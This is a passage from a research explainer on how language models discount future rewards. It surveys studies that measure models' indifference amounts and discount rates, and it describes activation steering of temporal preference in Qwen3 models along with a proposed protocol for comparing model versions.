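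Moore and colleagues then tested the helpers in 1,000 random environments with 8 to 20 states, five times in each. The simulated people had values of k between 0.1 and 5, made slightly random choices, and received a small penalty for each step towards the goal. The helper gained 1 when the person reached the goal, lost 1 when the person settled for the nearer reward, and lost 0.1 for each intervention. It had to learn from experience where the person's actions led.

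The helper with the factor 1/(1 + k) earned more than the one that modelled the person as hyperbolic. The hyperbolic helper predicted the person's valuations more accurately, but it missed more of the interventions that mattered. When Moore and colleagues gave it an accurate model of the environment, it did as well as a helper with perfect knowledge. It had therefore earned less because it planned with a poor model of the environment, much like the learners with little data that did better with a lower discount factor.

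The comparison varies more than the discount function, though. The exponential helper assumed that every intervention would work perfectly, while the hyperbolic one used the true, smaller effect. That alone would make the exponential helper more willing to intervene, and could account for some of its advantage. The simulated people also never changed their plans as time passed, so the experiment leaves out the preference reversals that distinguish hyperbolic from exponential discounting.

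Moore and colleagues suggest that a well-chosen exponential factor might also be good enough for inverse reinforcement learning. The factor 1/(1 + k) would be a poor choice. With k = 1, it gives a reward six steps away a weight of about 0.016, while the person gives it 0.14. Using this factor to infer the person's rewards would make a goal six steps away seem worth about nine times as much to the person as it is.

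## Measure the time preference of language models

A trained language model usually contains no discount factor that can be read directly, even if its training used discounting, as it did for the models that learned to reason more briefly. Researchers therefore offer the model a choice between a smaller reward sooner and a larger one later, much as economists do with people. They raise the later reward until the model switches to it. The amount at which it switches, called the indifference amount, shows how heavily the model discounts that delay.

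At step 2 of the three-offer example, an experimenter could hold the reward of 30 fixed and vary the reward due four steps later. An agent with a discount factor of 0.8 would wait if the later reward exceeded 30/0.8⁴ ≈ 73, while an agent with a factor of 0.75 would wait only if it exceeded about 95. The later reward in the example is 80, so the first agent waits and the second takes the 30.

### From answers to a discount curve

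In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had language models choose between $1,000 now and another sum after 1 to 60 months. The later sum ranged from $500 to $30,000. For each delay, they fitted a logistic (S-shaped) curve to the answers to find the indifference amount, the later sum that a model is as likely to choose as the $1,000. Dividing $1,000 by this amount gives the discount weight for that delay, if the value of money is proportional to the amount. They then fitted an exponential and a hyperbolic curve to the weights and compared the errors.

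The two shapes are easiest to tell apart at long delays. Suppose a model is indifferent between $1,000 now and $1,100 in a month:

| Delay | Indifference amount under hyperbolic discounting | Under exponential discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $1,100 | $1,100 |
| 12 months | $2,200 | $3,138 |
| 60 months | $7,000 | about $304,000 |

Answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o fitted a hyperbolic discount curve closely and an exponential one poorly. As models got larger, the hyperbolic curve fitted better and the exponential curve fitted worse. This trend covers only models with consistent answers, because Mazeika and colleagues left the others out of the main analysis.

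The shape of a discount curve doesn't show how much weight a model gives the future, so they can't infer from it that larger models give the future considerable weight. Hyperbolic weights eventually exceed exponential ones, but sometimes only at long delays. For example, a hyperbolic agent with k = 1 gives less weight than an exponential agent with γ = 0.8 to every reward between 1 and 11 steps away. To find out how patient a model is, we have to look at its discount weights.

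### How steeply models discount

Early studies found very steep discounting. In *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, Goli and Singh (2023) estimated the discount rate that made GPT's choices most likely, allowing for some randomness. The yearly rates were 172 to 195 per cent for prompts in languages whose grammar marks the future weakly, and 195 to 221 per cent for those in languages that mark it strongly. At these rates, a dollar due in a year is worth 31 to 37 cents now. In *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) fitted hyperbolic curves to choices with delays of one month to 50 years, and found that every model they tested discounted more steeply than people do.

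Newer models look much more patient. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models released between May 2024 and November 2025. Each model had to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum later, and explain its choice. The researchers asked each question 20 times and reversed the order of the options half the time.

For any annual interest rate, a perfectly consistent chooser would take the $100 when the later sum is below a certain amount and wait when it is above. Fish and colleagues looked for the rate whose pattern came closest to the model's answers. They also calculated a reliability score, which is 1 minus the remaining distance between the two. A score of 1 means perfect consistency, but a model that answered at random would still score about 0.5. These are the results for six of the models:

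| Model | Best-fit annual rate | Reliability | Rate for 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4% | 0.80 | 12.2% | 11.1% | 9.9% | 12.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 6.8% | 0.91 | 6.6% | 6.9% | 5.7% | 9.0% |
| GPT-4o | 6.7% | 0.87 | 12.7% | 6.4% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 0.98 | 5.4% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.4% | 0.95 | 6.8% | 5.2% | 5.3% | 5.5% |
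| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3% | 0.84 | 24.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% |

Reliability tended to be higher in newer models, but the rate showed no consistent trend. It fell from the older Claude model to the newer one and roughly doubled from the older Gemini model to the newer one. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (Cedro et al., 2026) also found that models differ in how they trade waiting time against money.

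Two checks support the measurements. When the prompt stated the user's interest rate, the 15 models that took this test chose correctly 94 to 100 per cent of the time, so they could do the arithmetic. Fish and colleagues also tested six models with 36 different names for the user. The model explained 97.9 per cent of the variation in the rates, and the names had no significant effect, though changing a name is a weak test of whether wording matters.

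Several models had their highest rate at one month, as hyperbolic discounting would predict. Fish and colleagues suggest that this could instead reflect a fixed cost of switching to the later payment. If a model discounted at a constant 5 per cent a year but also required an extra dollar to wait at all, its choices would imply rates of about 17 per cent for one month, 6.9 per cent for six months, 5.9 per cent for a year and 5.2 per cent for five years. GPT-4o's rates look similar. Larger sums would distinguish the two explanations. If the immediate payment were $10,000, the extra dollar would hardly matter, and the implied one-month rate would drop to 5.1 per cent.

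The models' explanations also include reasons other than time preference. In one of its 20 answers to the question, Gemini 3 Pro Preview chose $100 now over $105 in a month. It wrote that the user might need the cash, the payer might default, the user might forget to claim the money, and $5 was too little for the trouble of waiting.

### Answers that depend on the question

The same model can look patient or impatient depending on the questionnaire. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave models the Kirby questionnaire, a standard set of 27 choices between money today and more money later. The answers yield an estimate of k, the hyperbolic discount rate per day. Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, had a k of 0.0025, compared with about 0.013 for people. At these values, $100 due in 100 days is worth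 $80 today to the model and $43 to people.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues then varied the later reward in each question until the model's answer changed. This time, Qwen3-4B's median k was 0.018, which makes the $100 worth only $36. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, they found a switching point in only 10 of the 27 questions. In one of the others, the model chose $31 today over $620 in a week.

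The order of the options can matter more than their content. In another test, 30 models chose between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. With no deadline in the prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the ten-year option every time when it was listed second, but 23 per cent of the time when it was listed first. Its average of 62 per cent mostly reflects a tendency to pick the second option rather than moderate patience. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 usually chose the ten-year option in either order.

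Some prompts set a deadline of one, two or five years, which the ten-year option could not meet. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later version of the small model, still chose the ten-year option about half the time, because it nearly always picked whichever option was listed first. Only large commercial models chose correctly in at least 95 per cent of cases.

Instructions can also change a model's apparent discount factor. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) showed 12 models eight choices involving about 20 cents and asked for the number of the first question at which they would switch to the later payment. The researchers added an instruction to be "future-oriented" or "present-oriented" and compared the resulting discount factors, which could range from 0.62 to 0.95.

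Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3 mini came close to the maximum difference of 0.33. Some models, including GPT-4o, moved in the wrong direction. The two responsive models also became more impatient when the prompt described a national disaster, and more patient when it gave them the role of finance minister. So changing the system prompt can make a model's time preference appear to change, even if the model itself hasn't changed.

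Grok-3 and Gemma 3 gave identical answers in every trial. The format of this test makes it hard to tell whether they had a fixed time preference or just returned the same number without weighing the offers.

Some models' choices don't fit any ordinary kind of discounting. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, offered models sums of up to $85 with delays of up to 180 days. They described the answers with this formula:

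Chance of choosing the later reward = logistic function of (a + b × delay + c × premium)

The premium is the percentage by which the later reward exceeds the sooner one. An ordinary discounter has a negative b and a positive c, so it requires a larger premium for a longer wait. Qwen3-4B, with its reasoning mode on, required a smaller premium for a longer wait. Most of the other models, from the Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families, also did not show the ordinary pattern. Qwen3-8B was the clearest exception, but the premiums it required changed when the researchers turned its reasoning mode off.

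The design of the questions may have contributed to these results. In one of the two sets, Tak and colleagues rotated seven delays through each list of amounts instead of pairing every delay with every amount, which makes the effects of delay and amount harder to separate. But Qwen3-8B answered the same questions sensibly, so the design can't fully explain the results.

Asking whether Qwen3-4B's discount factor has changed makes sense only if a discount factor describes its choices. The large commercial models in *EconEvals* were much more consistent, which suggests that the question makes more sense for them.

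### Finding and shifting the preference inside a model

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also looked for the parts of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 that determine its choices between short-term and long-term options. In one method, activation patching, they ran the model on two prompts with different time horizons, copied the activations (the numbers a component computes) from one run into the other, and measured how much the answer changed.

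They identified components in layers 17 to 35, especially an attention component in layer 24. These layers make up a large part of the network and also carry information about whether a chain of reasoning contains errors. The researchers therefore found a region that influences temporal choice, but did not find a part dedicated to it.

They then changed the model's choices by activation steering. This involves the following steps:

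1. Collect pairs of short-term and long-term answers to the same questions.
2. Run the model on both kinds of answer and record its activations at one layer.
3. Subtract the average for the short-term answers from the average for the long-term ones. The result is a list of numbers, or vector, that points from "short-term" to "long-term".
4. Add a multiple of this vector to the activations while the model answers new questions. A negative multiple pushes it towards the short term.

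At the best setting, steering multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4. Slightly stronger steering made the model's writing worse. Steering worked best in layers 19 to 22, although the researchers could best distinguish short-term from long-term answers at layer 26. So the layer where a preference is easiest to detect may not be the best place to change it.

Mráz and Shenk (2026) applied the method to a larger model, Qwen3-32B, in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. They made the vector from 400 questions about short-term and long-term plans, such as whether a roadmap should cover the next 30 days or the next ten years. They then tested it on a different task, in which a user asks whether to take one sum of money now or another later. The later sum was 1 to 100 times the immediate one, and the delay ranged from an hour to ten years.

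For each delay, they estimated how many times the immediate sum the later one had to be before the model would recommend waiting. With their range of offers, the estimate amounts to

Multiplier = 100^A

where A is the share of the range, on a logarithmic scale, over which the model recommended taking the money now. These are the averages over all 12 delays, with steering at layer 40:

| Steering | Average multiplier | Share of answers in favour of waiting |
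|---|---|---|
| Towards the short term | 8.34 | 36.3% |
| None | 2.67 | 54.7% |
| Towards the long term | 1.12 | 80.4% |

The offers were the same in all three rows. Most of the change came at long delays, as we would expect if steering affected how the model treats time. With a ten-year delay and short-term steering, every usable answer recommended the immediate sum, even when the later sum was 100 times as large.

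Adding any large vector might disturb a model enough to change its answers. As a control, Mráz and Shenk repeated the experiment with random vectors of the same length, at right angles to the original ones. They divided the multiplier under negative steering by the multiplier under positive steering. Depending on the layer, this ratio was between 4.55 and 14.46 for the original vectors and between 0.39 and 1.69 for the random ones. The effects of the random vectors were therefore smaller and had no consistent direction.

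The control matters because a model that answered at random would have an A of 0.5 and a multiplier of 10, not far from 8.34. But random answers wouldn't explain the fall to 1.12 under the opposite steering, or the multipliers of about 15 that short-term steering produced at two other layers when Mráz and Shenk repeated the test with some randomness in the model's output.

It is less clear what the vector represents. Mráz and Shenk point out that long-term answers also tend to be more abstract and less urgent, so steering may have changed these qualities too. In a travel-planning test, moderate long-term steering made the model's itineraries more sensible, while short-term steering and very strong long-term steering made them worse.

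The strongest vectors were also large, up to almost 70 per cent of the size of the model's normal activations. Mráz and Shenk tested one model, with its reasoning mode off, and didn't check whether simply instructing it to think long-term would have had the same effect.

### Advice or the model's own preference?

In Mráz and Shenk's study, a user asks the model for advice, and in *EconEvals* the model chooses on a user's behalf. A good adviser considers what the user could earn on the money. If a savings account pays 5 per cent, even a perfectly patient adviser should recommend $100 now over $103 in a year. Discount rates of 4 to 7 per cent may therefore reflect only a model's rough knowledge of what money earns. If the rate changes between versions, the developer may have changed how cautious the model's financial advice is without changing how the model weighs early and late results in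 its own work.

Asking a model to choose for itself doesn't solve the problem, because a model has no obvious use for $100. The two responsive models made future-oriented choices when Mazyaki and colleagues told them to act as an AI. But both models also adapted to the role of finance minister, so their answers as an AI may describe how they expect an AI to choose.

Better evidence would come from tasks in which the model's own actions determine how soon results arrive. An experimenter could turn the three-offer example into such a task by letting the model collect points, without telling it how to weigh early points against late ones. If a new version chose to wait less often both in this task and in questions about a user's money, a change in financial advice alone would not explain both results well.

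### Testing whether a model changes its plans

A hyperbolic discount curve doesn't show that a model would abandon its plans. Mazeika and colleagues compared only money now with money later. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) uses a better design, which also offers the same two rewards with both moved far into the future. A model shows the hyperbolic pattern if it takes the smaller reward when that reward is immediate but waits for the larger one when both are distant.

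Even this design tests only what Halevy calls stationarity, because the model makes both choices from the same date. To test time consistency, the experimenter has to keep the payment dates fixed and move the date of the choice. For example, the experimenter could ask the model on 1 January, and again on 1 March, to choose between $100 on 1 March and $120 on 1 April.

An experimenter can change the date in a language model's prompt instead of waiting two months. But without a record of its January choice, the model has no earlier plan to abandon, so the experimenter should ask the March question both with and without that record. If the model chooses to wait only when the record is included, it may be keeping to its earlier choice even though its current ranking of the options has changed.

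### A protocol for comparing two versions

Suppose a developer updates a model and wants to know whether its time preference has changed. The following procedure would rule out most of the other explanations:

1. **Keep the conditions the same.** Use the same system prompt, reasoning mode and sampling settings for both versions. Ask each question many times, in several wordings and with the options in both orders. Test the old version twice to see how much its results vary by chance.
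2. **Check that both versions understand the task.** State an interest rate and see whether they follow it. Include choices with an obvious answer, such as $54 today or $54 in 117 days. (Qwen3-8B, playing a patient with a heroin addiction, chose to wait.)
3. **Offer rewards that arrive on the same date.** Include a choice between a certain sum and a gamble. If these choices have changed, the new version may value money or risk differently.
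4. **Measure the indifference amounts.** Pair every delay with every amount, and repeat the test with stakes 100 times as large. A fixed cost of waiting matters much less at the larger stakes.
5. **Remove other reasons to hurry.** State that the payment is guaranteed, that the amounts are adjusted for inflation and that the recipient neither needs cash nor can earn interest on it.
6. **Change what is at stake.** Use a user's money, other benefits such as health, and points that the model collects through its own actions.
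7. **Move the date of the choice.** Keep the payment dates fixed, and ask with and without a record of the earlier answer.

If the discount factor has changed, the indifference amounts should move further apart as the delay grows:

ln(new amount/old amount) = delay × ln(old factor/new factor)

For example, if the yearly factor falls from 0.95 to 0.90, the smallest delayed reward that the new version chooses over a given immediate one should be 1.06 times the old version's for a one-year delay, 1.31 times for five years and 1.72 times for ten. If the new version only gives extra weight to immediate rewards, the ratio will be the same at every delay.

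A difference between the versions would be good evidence of a changed time preference if it satisfies this formula, appears at both stakes and for all kinds of reward, and remains when the payment is guaranteed. Choices between rewards on the same date should also be unchanged. The last step would then show whether either version changes its plans as time passes. Even then, we can't tell from choices alone whether a version has a lower discount factor or rewards that shrink with the date.

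The *EconEvals* results for the two Gemini models show how far existing data can take us. If we treat the rates as continuously compounded, the models' indifference amounts for $100 now are:

| Delay | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $100.57 | $102.09 | $1.52 |
| 6 months | $102.63 | $106.40 | $3.77 |
| 1 year | $105.44 | $112.75 | $7.31 |
| 5 years | $131.65 | $156.83 | $25.18 |

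A fixed cost of waiting can't explain the whole change, because it would add about the same amount at every delay. A lower discount factor alone doesn't fit either, because five years is 60 times as long as one month, but the logarithm of the ratio between the amounts is only about 12 times as large. A lower factor combined with a premium on immediate money would fit better, and so would a more hyperbolic curve. But Gemini 3 Pro Preview's output also included the risk that the payer might default, so the next step would be to repeat the questions with a guaranteed payment.
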